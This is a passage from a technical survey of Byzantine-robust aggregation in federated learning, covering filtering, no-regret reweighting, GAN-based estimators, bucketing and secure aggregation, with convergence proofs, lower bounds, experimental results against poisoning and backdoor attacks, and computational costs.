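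To estimate the gradient, the server must also search over all distributions with bounded variance, which Zhu, Jiao and Jordan acknowledge nobody can do exactly in general. They suggest searching only distributions that a neural network can generate, or adding a penalty for large variance to the objective. If the generator cannot produce the honest distribution, the first step of the proof no longer holds.

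The best size for the discriminator also depends on the amount of data. With 5,000 points in 100 dimensions, Gao and colleagues measured an error of 0.19 for a JS-GAN with two hidden units and 0.34 with twenty. With 50,000 points, twenty units worked best. A server receives only one vector per worker in each round, so even 5,000 points would require 5,000 workers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also found the GAN sensitive to its settings in their federated tests.

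Wang and Tan address the training problem by replacing the neural network with a simpler discriminator, a weighted sum of fixed functions and of their products for pairs of coordinates. Each fixed function is zero up to one of five points along a coordinate and then rises linearly. For suitable objectives, the gap is then a concave function of the weights, so the server can use standard methods to find the best discriminator for any candidate. This removes the trap in which w could not change sign. The search for the best candidate is still non-convex, but a single non-convex minimisation is usually easier than a non-convex min-max problem.

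The simpler discriminator has drawbacks. Wang and Tan estimate the covariance matrix together with the mean, and one of their methods has a corruption term of order ε√d in the covariance error, averaged over the matrix, where the optimum is ε. Their theory assumes Gaussian data and far more data points than dimensions. The number of pairwise products also grows with the square of the dimension, so a model with only 10,000 parameters has about 50 million pairs of coordinates.

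## From one robust average to a whole training run

The guarantees for filtering, no-regret reweighting and GAN-based estimation cover a single average at a model chosen in advance. A training run takes hundreds of averages, each at a model that depends on all the earlier averages. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the version of their federated-learning paper that also covers privacy, extends the guarantees to the whole run. In this extension, the filter can lose most of its advantage over the coordinate-wise median.

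### How the errors add up

Let F(w) be the expected loss of the model w on a new data point, and let w* be the model that minimises it. F has smoothness constant L, meaning that its gradients at two models a distance r apart differ by at most Lr. The strong-convexity constant λ is the smallest rate at which F curves upward in any direction, and it is never larger than L. Suppose that in every round the server's update G is within Δ of the true gradient ∇F(wₜ), and that the step size is 1/L.

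1. With the exact gradient, the squared distance to w* after the step would be ‖wₜ − w*‖² − (2/L)⟨wₜ − w*, ∇F(wₜ)⟩ + ‖∇F(wₜ)‖²/L².
2. For a smooth and strongly convex F, the inner product ⟨wₜ − w*, ∇F(wₜ)⟩ is at least Lλ/(L + λ) · ‖wₜ − w*‖² + ‖∇F(wₜ)‖²/(L + λ). After substitution, the terms with ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² add up to at most zero, because λ ≤ L. The squared distance therefore shrinks at least by the factor 1 − 2λ/(L + λ), and the distance itself by 1 − λ/(L + λ).
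3. The error in G moves the new model by at most Δ/L. If the new model lies outside the allowed parameter space, the server replaces it with the nearest allowed one, which cannot increase the distance to w*.

Together, these steps give

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(L + λ)) · ‖wₜ − w*‖ + Δ/L.

The effect of the starting point shrinks toward zero over many rounds. The errors form a geometric series with sum (Δ/L) · (L + λ)/λ, which is at most 2Δ/λ. For L = 1 and λ = 0.01, the initial distance shrinks a thousandfold in about 700 rounds, and the errors contribute up to 101Δ to the remaining distance.

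An attacker can come close to this limit. Suppose F is quadratic and the corrupted workers always shift the update by Δ along the direction in which F is flattest. The model then converges to the point where the true gradient cancels the shift, a distance Δ/λ from w*. A flat loss therefore magnifies the error of any aggregation rule, and only a smaller Δ can reduce this distance.

### Convex and non-convex losses

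If F is convex but has no positive λ, gradient steps don't correct errors along flat directions, so the model's distance from w* can grow by Δ/L in every round. Zhu and colleagues therefore limit the run to LD₀/Δ rounds, where D₀ is the initial distance, so that the distance can at most double. They prove that the final loss then exceeds the minimum by at most 16D₀Δ + Δ²/(2L).

When the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks, each round changes it by at most (Δ² − ‖∇F(wₜ)‖²)/(2L), so the loss falls whenever the true gradient is longer than Δ. After T rounds, the smallest squared gradient norm in the run is at most 2L(F(w₀) − F(w*))/T + Δ². The server can approximately identify a suitable round because each update G is within Δ of the true gradient. But the gradient is also small near a saddle point or a poor local minimum, so this guarantee is only weak evidence that the trained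 network is good.

All three results have the same form as those Yin and colleagues proved for the median and the trimmed mean, and the rules differ only in the value of Δ.

### Why one guarantee per round is not enough

The bound for a single average holds with probability 1 − δ when the model does not depend on the data. In training, only the starting model meets this condition. Yin and colleagues point out that the workers' data stays fixed throughout training, so each later model depends on the same data that the workers use to compute the next gradients. The corrupted workers make this worse, because they know the data and can influence which models training produces.

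Suppose the bound fails with probability 1% at any model chosen in advance. Then among a million candidate models, it fails at 10,000 on average. Attackers with enough computing power could find one of these models, where the honest data happen to be unrepresentative, and steer the run towards it.

Using fresh data in every round would avoid the problem. The bound would then need to hold only in T independent rounds, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(T/δ). But if the workers split a fixed data set into T parts, each gradient averages only n/T points and its error grows by a factor of √T, or about 26 for 700 rounds.

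Chen and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their analysis of the geometric median of group averages. They solved it by proving that the aggregated gradient is accurate at every model simultaneously. The gradient error is therefore small at any model a run could reach, however the run depends on the data.

### Covering the parameter space

Zhu and colleagues prove such a uniform guarantee in four steps.

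1. Choose a grid of models so that every allowed model is within a distance γ of a grid point. If the parameter space has diameter D, then N = (1 + D/γ)^d points are enough.
2. Require the bound for a single average to fail with probability at most δ/N at each grid point. The probability that it fails anywhere on the grid is then at most δ.
3. Compare any other model with the nearest grid point. Each honest gradient differs by at most Lγ between the two. The output of the aggregation rule may still jump, for example because the filter stops one step earlier. But both outputs are weighted means with small variance and a large overlap, so by the small-variance argument the jump is no larger than the order of the existing error bound.
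4. Set γ = 1/(nmL), which makes Lγ negligible.

The demand for a smaller failure probability replaces log(1/δ) by

log(N/δ) = d log(1 + nmDL) + log(1/δ).

How much this matters depends on where log(1/δ) appears in the original bound. If it multiplies d, as in √(d log(1/δ)/m), the sampling term becomes d/√m up to logarithms. If it is added to d, as in √((d + log(1/δ))/m), the sampling term remains √(d/m) up to logarithms.

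Let n = 100, m = d = 1,000, D = L = 1 and δ = 0.05. The grid has about 10^5,000 points, and the log(1/δ) term grows from about 3 to about 11,500. The term with the product rises from 1.7 to 107, while the term with the sum rises from 1.0 to 3.5.

### The two thresholds

Zhu and colleagues give two stopping thresholds for the filter, which differ in how they depend on δ. The multiplicative threshold contains d times log(d/δ), while the additive one contains d log d plus log(1/δ). No-regret reweighting has the same choice of thresholds.

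The multiplicative threshold keeps the filter's breakdown point of 1/2, but it depends on δ, so the proof for a whole run assumes the server has raised it accordingly. In the example with 1,000 workers and ε = 0.1, the raised threshold is about 115,000 times the filter's basic threshold. The corrupted workers could then shift the average by about 190σ/√n, or 19σ, before the filter removed anything. A much lower threshold would be sensible, but this theorem would not cover it.

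The additive threshold comes from a result in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, by Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia. A few extreme honest gradients can inflate the measured variance of the whole honest group. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, removing a number of honest gradients of order εm + log(1/δ) leaves a group with small variance in every direction. The robust rule works as long as such a group exists. It treats the extreme honest gradients as corrupted, which adds a term of order log(1/δ) to the number of corrupted gradients.

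For the same reason, log(1/δ) must be well below m. After covering, log(1/δ) is about d log(nmDL), so there must be many more workers than parameters. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia note that essentially the same filter works when σ² is unknown, provided we know how large a fraction it may have to discard.

A uniform guarantee can also be proved without the covering argument. Su and Xu (2018), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, had already analysed a filter over a whole run. They used a new inequality for random matrices to show that the measured covariance of the honest gradients is close to its true value at all models at once. In their setting, the final error is of order √(ε/n) + √(d/(mn)) after a number of rounds proportional to log(mn), so the sampling term d/√(mn) is not inherent to filtering.

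*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a uniform guarantee. Its proof uses one high-probability event that covers a whole neighbourhood of the true parameters, so it does not need to account separately for the number of rounds. However, the paper assumes that this event occurs, and warns that being able to run its algorithm does not verify the assumption.

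### The smallest possible error

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no protocol can guarantee a final error below the order of σ√(ε/n + d/(mn)), even with unlimited computation. The proof uses the loss f(w; z) = ‖w − z‖², for which the best model is the mean of the data distribution, so training amounts to estimating that mean. An honest worker whose n data points average to z̄ᵢ returns the gradient 2(w − z̄ᵢ), from which the server can calculate z̄ᵢ. Later rounds reveal the same z̄ᵢ, so if each corrupted worker also sticks to one value, the server gains no new information after the first round.

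The corruption term comes from a pair of indistinguishable cases like the one for a single round, now with n data points per worker. In one case, every data point is 0. In the other, a data point is 0 with probability 1 − ε′ and otherwise equals

(σ/3) · √((1 − ε′)/ε′), where ε′ = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/n).

For small ε, ε′ is about ε/n. A worker has at least one nonzero data point with probability 1 − (1 − ε′)ⁿ, which is exactly ε. The distributions of the workers' averages therefore differ by ε in total variation, and an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the workers can hide the difference. The two means are about (σ/3)√(ε/n) apart, so the server's estimate must be off by at least half that distance in one of the cases.

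With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, about one data point in 950 has the value 10.3σ, so roughly a tenth of the workers hold such a point. The mean is 0.011σ.

The sampling term σ√(d/(mn)) is the usual limit for estimating a d-dimensional mean from mn honest data points. An earlier lower bound by Yin and colleagues, of order ε/√n + 1/√(mn), treated d as a constant. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) credits Zhu and colleagues with accounting for d. Their bound has √ε in place of ε because it allows distributions with rare, large values. The bound assumes workers reuse their data, so it leaves open whether a server could do better by combining rounds with fresh data.

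### The rates compared

The table gives the order of Δ for each rule over a whole run. For strongly convex losses, the final distance from w* is at most 2Δ/λ. The last two columns use ε = 0.1, n = 100, d = 1,000 and σ = 1, and omit constants and all logarithms except log d.

| Rule | Rate | Proved breakdown point | m = 1,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | σ√(εd/n + d²/(mn)) | 1/2 | 3.32 | 1.00 |
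| Filter, multiplicative threshold | σ√(ε/n + d²/(mn)) | 1/2 | 3.16 | 0.10 |
| No-regret, multiplicative threshold | σ√(ε/n + d²/(mn)) | 1/6 | 3.16 | 0.10 |
| Filter or no-regret, additive threshold | σ√(ε/n + d log d/(mn)) | unspecified constant | 0.26 | 0.033 |
| GAN | σ(√ε + (d/m)^(1/4))/√n | unspecified constant | 0.13 | 0.049 |
| Bucketed no-regret | σ√(ε/n + d log d/(mn)) | unspecified constant | 0.26 | 0.033 |
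| Bucketed filter | σ√(ε/n + d/(mn)) | unspecified constant | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Lower bound for any rule | σ√(ε/n + d/(mn)) | at most 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.032 |

The rates come from the comparison table of Zhu and colleagues, because their main theorem omits the factor 1/√n from its two bounds for the additive threshold. The GAN entry follows the proof. Writing its two parts under a single root would give 0.10 instead of 0.13 for 1,000 workers, a difference small enough to be covered by the constant factor. The breakdown point for no-regret reweighting is 1/6, as given in this version of the paper; the other version gives 1/3.

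With 1,000 workers, the filter with the multiplicative threshold is barely better than the median. The total error is the square root of the sum of a corruption part and a sampling part, which are 1 and 10 for the median. The filter reduces the corruption part to 0.001 but leaves the sampling part at 10, so the total error falls only from 3.32 to 3.16.

In general, the median's corruption part divided by its sampling part is εm/d, the number of corrupted workers divided by the number of parameters. The multiplicative threshold therefore brings a large gain only when the corrupted workers outnumber the parameters. With a million workers, 100,000 of them corrupted, and 1,000 parameters, the filter's error is a tenth of the median's. With a billion parameters, the bound would give the same tenfold advantage only with about 100 billion corrupted workers.

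The additive threshold's value of 0.26 at 1,000 workers looks much better, but its theorem does not apply there because it requires log(1/δ) to be a small fraction of m, and the covering argument raises log(1/δ) to about 11,500. Bucketing has the same problem. The GAN's theorem does not apply either, because it requires √(d/m) to be small and here it equals 1. None of the low values in that column is therefore guaranteed. With a million workers, log(1/δ) is about 18,400, less than 2% of m, and the additive threshold has a real advantage. If D = L = 1, including the logarithms from the covering argument raises its error from 0.033 to only 0.035, but raises the filter's error with the multiplicative threshold from 0.10 to 0.43.

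The table's rate favours the median because it omits the skewness term S/n from the analysis by Yin and colleagues, where S bounds the absolute skewness of each coordinate. For these values, that term can add as much as 0.32S to the error.

No rule in the table combines the best rate with a breakdown point of 1/2. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether any efficient rule can do both.

### Bucketing

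Bucketing averages the gradients in small random groups and gives only the group averages to the robust rule. It comes from median-of-means, an older estimator that takes the median of several group averages. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia showed that bucketing followed by a filter, or any similar rule, removes the log d factor from the sampling term of a single average.

Averaging gradients in buckets of b workers leaves the order of the corruption term unchanged. The average of b honest workers has 1/b the variance of a single worker's gradient, so its standard deviation in any direction falls from σ/√n to σ/√(bn). One corrupted worker is enough to corrupt a bucket, so the corrupted fraction can rise from ε to as much as bε. The corruption term is then of order √(bε) · σ/√(bn) = σ√(ε/n), as before. Averaging also dampens the rare extreme gradients that would otherwise inflate the measured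 variance.

Zhu and colleagues state that the bucketed rules match the lower bound exactly. This holds for a single average, but over a whole run the proof as given leaves a logarithmic gap, because its covering argument multiplies d by log(1 + nmDL), while the theorem states d + log(1 + nmDL). The theorem also gives both bucketed rules the same rate, while their table adds log d for the no-regret version.

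Bucketing lowers the breakdown point. If 20 of 100 workers are corrupted, a random pair contains no corrupted worker with probability (80/100) × (79/99) ≈ 0.64, so about 36% of the buckets are corrupted, compared with 20% of the workers. The expected share rises to 49% for groups of three and 60% for groups of four, and no rule can handle 60%.

When gradients are averaged in pairs, the fraction of corrupted buckets already exceeds every breakdown point proved for no-regret reweighting with small capped steps. The filter's guarantee still applies, but its bound on the corruption error grows from 1.63σ/√n to about 3.0σ/√n, even though each pair's average has half the variance of a single gradient.

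Bucketing can increase the filter's error, as the ten gradients in the plane show. Pairing them gives five buckets. With probability 8/9, the two corrupted workers land in different buckets, so 40% of the buckets are corrupted. The honest variance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the filter's basic threshold for a corrupted fraction of 0.4 is 30 times the honest variance, or 7.5. The largest variance among all ten gradients was only 6.16, and averaging in groups can't increase it. The filter therefore stops at once and returns the plain average, with an error of 1.2, compared with 0.06 without bucketing.

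The number of buckets also needs care. The protocol of Zhu and colleagues uses εm + log(1/δ) buckets, rounded down. For 100 workers, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that gives 22 buckets of at least four workers each, and most of the buckets would be corrupted. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia give the number only up to a constant, which has to be large enough to keep most buckets uncorrupted. The bucketed no-regret rule of Zhu and colleagues assumes that at most a tenth of the buckets are corrupted, so even with two workers per bucket, it can handle only about 5% of workers being corrupted.

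Bucketing also prevents the robust rule from benefiting when the honest gradients are well behaved. For Gaussian gradients with known covariance, a filter can reach a corruption term of order ε√log(1/ε) without bucketing, but Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia point out that the term stays at order √ε with bucketing. Their bucket size is of order 1/ε, so a constant fraction of the buckets may be corrupted, and each honest bucket average still deviates from the mean by about σ√ε.

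### Secure aggregation within buckets

A worker's gradient can reveal information about its data. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let the server learn the sum of the workers' vectors without seeing any individual vector. In the version that Zhu and colleagues analyse, each pair of workers shares a random vector, which one worker adds to its gradient and the other subtracts from its own. Each message looks like random noise by itself, but the random vectors cancel in the sum.

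Secure aggregation normally rules out robust aggregation, because a filter has to inspect individual gradients, which secure aggregation hides. Bucketing makes the two compatible, since the robust rule needs only the average of each bucket. The workers in a bucket run secure aggregation among themselves, and the server filters the bucket averages. Earlier proposals used either joint computation among the workers, which requires them to stay online, or two servers that do not collude.

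The protocol protects against a server that follows the rules but tries to infer private data from what it receives. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers in a limited range, so the workers must first clip and round their gradients. Zhu and colleagues argue that these steps change only the constants in the error bounds.

The server provably learns nothing beyond the bucket sums, but these sums may still reveal a good deal. A bucket of two combines each gradient with only one other. Random regrouping in every round can weaken the protection further if gradients change slowly. For example, if the server sees the sums for workers 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 in three different rounds, and the gradients have stayed the same, it can work out all three. Larger buckets would hide individual gradients better, but with a fifth of the workers corrupted, buckets of four would already make the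 robust rule fail.

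## The direct test on image classifiers

Zhu and colleagues tested filtering, no-regret reweighting and GAN-based estimation in real training runs, alongside older robust rules. This is the closest to a direct comparison of the three methods, although they ran the GAN only in a separate test with a different set-up. The evidence is early and comes from small models, and the researchers were testing protocols they had proposed themselves.

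### Design of the main test

The models classified small greyscale images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each model had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers. The 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted, received the training images at random, about 600 each if the split was even. In every round, each honest worker trained its copy of the model for five epochs (passes over its images) and sent the server the change in the parameters.

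The largest directional variance of the whole model took too much computation to find, so Zhu and colleagues cut each layer into pieces of 1,000 coordinates and ran the rules on each piece separately, which weakens the guarantee. They also set the variance bound by hand, at 10⁻⁵ for most attacks.

The corrupted workers used six published attacks with different aims:

- The Krum attack and the trimmed-mean attack aim to lower the model's accuracy by defeating the rules they are named after.
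- Inner-product manipulation aims to turn the server's update against the true gradient.
- Model poisoning, model replacement and the distributed backdoor attack aim to plant a backdoor, so that the model misclassifies inputs of the attacker's choice but otherwise works normally.

The nine rival rules were the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, Krum, three versions of Bulyan, and three newer protocols, two by Karimireddy and colleagues and one by Velicheti and colleagues. Krum, by Blanchard and colleagues, favours updates with many close neighbours. Bulyan is a wrapper for another rule.

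### Results under the six attacks

The filter and no-regret reweighting performed well under every attack, while each competing method failed under at least one. The table lists the failures that Zhu and colleagues name.

| Rule | Attacks under which it failed |
|---|---|
| Filter | none |
| No-regret reweighting | none |
| Krum, and Bulyan with Krum | Krum attack |
| Trimmed mean | trimmed-mean attack, model poisoning |
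| Median | model poisoning |
| Bulyan with the trimmed mean or the median | model poisoning |

The choice of attacks favoured the filter and no-regret reweighting. Krum and the trimmed mean were each tested against an attack designed to defeat them, but none of the six attacks was designed to defeat a filter, for example by placing false updates just below its threshold. However, tailored attacks can't explain all the failures, since the median was defeated by model poisoning, which wasn't designed to target it.

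The random split of the images also helped, because it makes the honest updates similar, as the theory assumes, so false ones are easier to detect. *Towards Bidirectional Protection in Federated Learning* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that the filter did clearly worse when each worker held only three of the ten digits.

That earlier paper also gives exact figures for the filter with a random split, 20 workers and five of them corrupted.

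| Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 97.48% | 84.66% |
| Accuracy under the Krum attack | 96.85% | 84.87% |
| Accuracy under the trimmed-mean attack | 96.15% | 84.75% |
| Success of model poisoning | 0% | 20% |
| Success of model replacement | 17.53% | 14.18% |
| Success of the distributed backdoor | 1.62% | 7.38% |

With the filter, the attacks on accuracy lowered it by at most 1.3 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was slightly higher with an attack than without one, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise. The filter was less successful against backdoors, and model replacement still worked in about one case in six. A backdoor may need only the kind of small, steady shift that the filter's guarantee allows. The results for model poisoning are all multiples of 20%, which suggests the attack had only a few target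 images, so the 20% on Fashion-MNIST could be a single image.

### Bucketing and Sever

The bucketed versions of the filter and no-regret reweighting did worse than the plain versions in the 2023 test, although their theoretical rates are better. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this is because bucketing lowers the breakdown point. But both plain rules coped with 40% corruption in a separate test. With a fifth of the workers corrupted, only buckets of three or more could raise the corrupted share above 40%, so the explanation is less convincing for buckets of two.

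Bucketing did less harm in the 2020 tests. On MNIST, the bucketed filter reached 94.86% accuracy under the Krum attack and 95.38% under the trimmed-mean attack, compared with 95.41% for the baseline, bucketed averaging without an attack. All three accuracies are one to two points below those of the unbucketed filter. Averaging the averages of equal buckets gives the plain average, so some difference between the runs other than bucketing must have lowered the baseline.

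Zhu and colleagues also tried Sever, a method by Diakonikolas and colleagues that uses outlier scores less often. The server trains until the model converges, then scores the updates, removes the suspicious workers and trains again. Sever needed many more rounds than the other rules and did not stop model poisoning on MNIST.

### Raising the corrupted fraction

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of corrupted workers on MNIST to measure the breakdown point. The filter and no-regret reweighting both worked well up to ε = 0.4. No-regret reweighting broke down at ε = 0.5, where no rule can be guaranteed to work.

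This result is better than the proven guarantee for no-regret reweighting, whose proved breakdown point is at most 1/3. It fits the conjecture by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt that the true breakdown point is 1/2. Even the main test, with ε = 0.2, was outside the published bound for workers that train locally for several steps.

But it is weak support for the conjecture, because surviving one attack doesn't show that an estimator would survive the worst possible one. Classification accuracy is also a coarse measure of the error in the averaged gradient. A model can classify digits well even if every update is somewhat wrong, as long as the updates mostly point in a useful direction.

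### The separate GAN test

A GAN needs many samples, so Zhu and colleagues raised the number of workers to 1,000, with 200 of them corrupted. They split the parameters into blocks of 100 coordinates and set the variance bound to 10⁻³. The learning rate was 0.1, compared with 0.001 in most of the main test. The filter and no-regret reweighting ran under the same conditions, so the comparison within this test is fair. But the test is much narrower than the main one, with results only for MNIST, either without an attack or under the trimmed-mean attack.

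The GAN was less accurate than both the filter and no-regret reweighting. It usually ran faster, but its results depended on its hyper-parameters, the settings chosen before training. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this dependence makes the GAN harder to use in practice. A server under attack has no training run free of corrupted workers on which to tune these settings.

The result seems to contradict the simulations by Wu and colleagues, in which a JS-GAN was often more accurate than a filter. The amount of data may explain the difference, since those simulations also had 100 dimensions but used 50,000 points instead of 1,000. In this test, with ten workers per coordinate, √(d/m) is 0.32, and adding ε = 0.2 gives 0.52. The GAN's theorem holds only when this sum is below a small constant, so it probably doesn't apply to this test.

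The small scale of the updates may also be a cause. With a variance bound of 10⁻³, σ is about 0.03, and a typical honest piece of 100 coordinates deviates from the mean by at most about 0.3. If the experiment's discriminator met the theorem's limits and the server did not rescale the updates, the GAN would have behaved much like the plain average unless the false updates were very large.

With the larger number of workers, Krum and the two protocols by Karimireddy and colleagues were less accurate than the other rules even without an attack, and the gap was wider than with 100 workers. Zhu and colleagues left out Bulyan because the version with Krum would have taken about 200 hours per round.

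### Fewer samples than dimensions

In the main test, the server received only 100 updates for each piece of 1,000 coordinates. Having so few updates inflates the measured variance of the honest ones. For 80 Gaussian updates, the measured variance would be about 21σ² in the direction where it is largest, far above the filter's basic threshold of 4.44σ². The bound that Zhu and colleagues set by hand therefore had to allow for the small number of workers as well as the true variance.

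Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, examined this problem directly by comparing about a dozen estimators on ordinary data sets, without gradients or a GAN. In the basic experiment, the honest points were Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. A tenth of the points were false and formed a tight cluster, about as far from the honest mean as a typical honest point.

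Two of the estimators, projected gradient descent and quantum entropy scoring, are closely related to no-regret reweighting. Projected gradient descent subtracts from the weights instead of multiplying them. Quantum entropy scoring is the many-direction method of Dong, Hopkins and Li, but this implementation deletes the highest-scoring points instead of reweighting them.

The table gives average errors over five runs in 500 dimensions. The last row is a calculation.

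| Estimator | Error, 500 points | Seconds, 500 points | Error, 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | under 0.001 | 2.74 |
| Filter, usual threshold | 13.49 | 0.48 | 17.06 |
| Filter, raised threshold | 1.07 | 0.20 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, usual threshold | 20.81 | 2.70 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, raised threshold | 1.04 | 0.71 | 1.70 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.08 | 82.4 | 1.68 |
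| Average of the honest points alone | 1.05 | – | 1.67 |

With the usual threshold, the filter's error was more than five times that of the plain average. That threshold is 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.69 for ε = 0.1, but the largest measured variance of 500 honest points in 500 dimensions is about 4. The filter therefore kept deleting points until very few were left. Quantum entropy scoring had an error close to 22.4, the typical error from picking a single honest point at random.

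Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

(1 + √(d/m) + 10/√m)²,

where m is the number of points. This is about 6.0 for 500 points and 10.8 for 200. With this one change, the filter and quantum entropy scoring were almost as accurate as the average of the honest points alone. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median did considerably worse, and with many false points they did worse than even the plain average.

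Median-of-means, one of the simpler estimators, takes the coordinate-wise median of group averages, here ten of them. With enough data it was nearly as accurate as the filter, which is suspicious. If the groups of 50 were random, almost every group would contain several false points, so all ten averages and their median would shift by about as much as the plain average. The result makes more sense if the false points were concentrated in a few groups, for instance because the code split the data in order.

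### When the variance differs between directions

The raised threshold did not help the filter on real data. Anderson and Phillips took 400 sentences containing the word "field", meaning open land, and computed the vectors that four language models use to represent the word. They then replaced up to 45% of these vectors with vectors for "field" meaning an area of study. The vectors had between 384 and 768 dimensions. The filter failed badly with all four models and was worse than the plain average even when no vectors had been replaced. Quantum entropy scoring was almost as accurate as the average of the honest vectors, but only with an extra rule that stopped it after it had deleted more than 2ε of the data.

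The likely cause is again a threshold that was too low. The filter estimated the average variance over all coordinates and used that value for every direction. If honest vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, their largest variance exceeds the threshold and the filter deletes honest vectors. Changing how the filter selected points to delete did not meaningfully reduce its error on corrupted data, and the stopping rule helped only slightly.

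This was the filter for Gaussian data with known covariance. The filter of Zhu and colleagues needs only a bound on the largest variance in any direction, so variances that differ between directions do not violate its assumptions. But a server that estimates the bound from the average variance would make the same mistake.

When the honest points came from a distribution with frequent extreme values, the filter, quantum entropy scoring and projected gradient descent were all more accurate than the average of the honest points, which is a poor estimate for such data. But when the honest points formed three separate clusters, the filter and projected gradient descent got worse as the corrupted fraction rose. Anderson and Phillips suspect that these two methods removed one of the honest clusters.

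### A filter that needs no variance bound

The threshold caused most of these failures, so a filter without a threshold would be valuable. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) proposes such a filter, which needs only an upper bound on the number of corrupted workers.

1. Give every worker a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the largest directional variance. If this variance is the lowest so far, store the mean.
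3. Multiply each weight by 1 − sᵢ/s_max, as in the ordinary filter.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the total weight falls below (1 − 2ε)m, then return the stored mean.

The advantage is visible in the example of ten gradients in the plane. With the corrupted pair at (0, 6), the first reweighting removes the pair and lowers the largest variance from 6.16 to 0.51. The second removes the four workers at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which brings the total weight below 6, so the server returns the mean from before that step. This mean has an error of 0.06. The ordinary filter has the same error with a good threshold, but an error of 1 when its threshold is too low.

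The method also defeats the attack that stays just below the threshold. With the pair at (0, 3.3), the new filter still reweights the gradients, finds a lower variance and returns a mean with an error of 0.11, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary filter.

Allouah and colleagues report that the filter performed better than the alternatives under attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. However, the workers in their system also add random noise to their updates to protect their data. This noise makes false updates harder to detect, so the accuracies are not comparable with those of Zhu and colleagues.

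### Spectral filtering on larger models

Other filters based on the covariance of the updates have been tested on larger models. One is RandEigen, a faster filter by Lee and colleagues. Another, from the preprint *Spectral Sentinel* (2025), works on compressed updates. With this filter and 40% of the workers corrupted, a ResNet-50 image classifier reached 82.4% accuracy on handwritten characters, compared with 84.9% without corruption. The four rival rules named for this test reached between 55.7% and 74.1%.

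The preprint also reports results for two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. With the filter, an image classifier reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 81.7% without corruption and 58.4% with the best rival method. GPT-2-Medium, a 2019 language model, reached a perplexity of 24.3 (lower is better) when fine-tuned with the filter, compared with 21.1 without corruption and at least 52.8 with every rival method.

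*Spectral Sentinel* tests its filter against an attack tuned to the filter's own detection threshold, which Zhu and colleagues did not do. Accuracy under this attack was 78.1%, about four points lower than under the attack in the main comparison, and the server also had to limit the length of the updates. These are the developers' own measurements of a different filter, so they are weak evidence about Zhu and colleagues' filter and hardly any evidence about no-regret reweighting or GANs.

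## Running the estimators on a full-size model

The running times that Zhu and colleagues publish suggest that the filter and no-regret reweighting are both too slow for a model with a billion parameters. Most of that time is spent on a single step, which the server can avoid.

### The published costs

Zhu and colleagues report that one robust average takes on the order of εm²d³ operations with the filter and (m + d³)d with no-regret reweighting. The coordinate-wise median takes about md. For m = 100 workers, ε = 0.1 and d = 10⁹ parameters, these formulas give 10³⁰, 10³⁶ and 10¹¹ operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 30,000 years to compute one average with the filter.

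The d³ comes from a full eigendecomposition, which finds all d eigenvectors of the d × d covariance matrix. No-regret reweighting needs order d rounds, each with d³ operations for the decomposition and about m for updating the weights, for a total of (m + d³)d. The filter needs at most 2εm steps, so the same reasoning gives εmd³. Lee and colleagues list this figure. Zhu and colleagues list one that is larger by a factor of m, and they do not explain the extra factor.

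Storage is just as large a problem. For a model with a billion parameters, the covariance matrix has 10¹⁸ entries and takes up four million terabytes at four bytes per entry. The 100 gradients take up 0.4 terabytes.

### Finding the direction without the covariance matrix

Both methods use only one of the d eigenvectors, the direction of largest variance. The power method finds it by starting from a random vector u, multiplying it by the covariance matrix Σ, rescaling the result to length 1 and repeating. Each multiplication stretches u most along the direction of largest variance, so after rescaling, the other components shrink with each repetition.

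The server can do the multiplication without ever forming Σ, because

Σu = q₁a₁(g₁ − μ) + … + qₘaₘ(gₘ − μ), where aᵢ = (gᵢ − μ) · u.

Computing the m numbers aᵢ takes about md multiplications, and adding up the weighted vectors takes another md. Hopkins and colleagues find their approximate direction this way and report that each round takes about md operations, up to logarithmic factors.

Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, also point out that filtering needs only repeated power iteration, but that it may have to find as many as order d directions, taking md² operations in total. That figure assumes more workers than parameters. With fewer workers, the limit of 2εm steps is lower, and the filter takes about εm²d operations. No-regret reweighting takes order d rounds of md operations each, which gives the md² total that Hopkins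 and colleagues state. With a billion parameters and 100 workers, that total is still 10²⁰ operations before constants.

### Working from inner products

When there are far fewer workers than parameters, the server can work more efficiently by computing the inner product of every pair of gradients once. It can then compute the outlier scores in every later step from these m² numbers. The following procedure and its resource requirements are derived here from the two algorithms and are not a published result.

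1. Compute the m × m matrix H with entries Hᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ. Since H is symmetric, this takes about m²d/2 multiplications.
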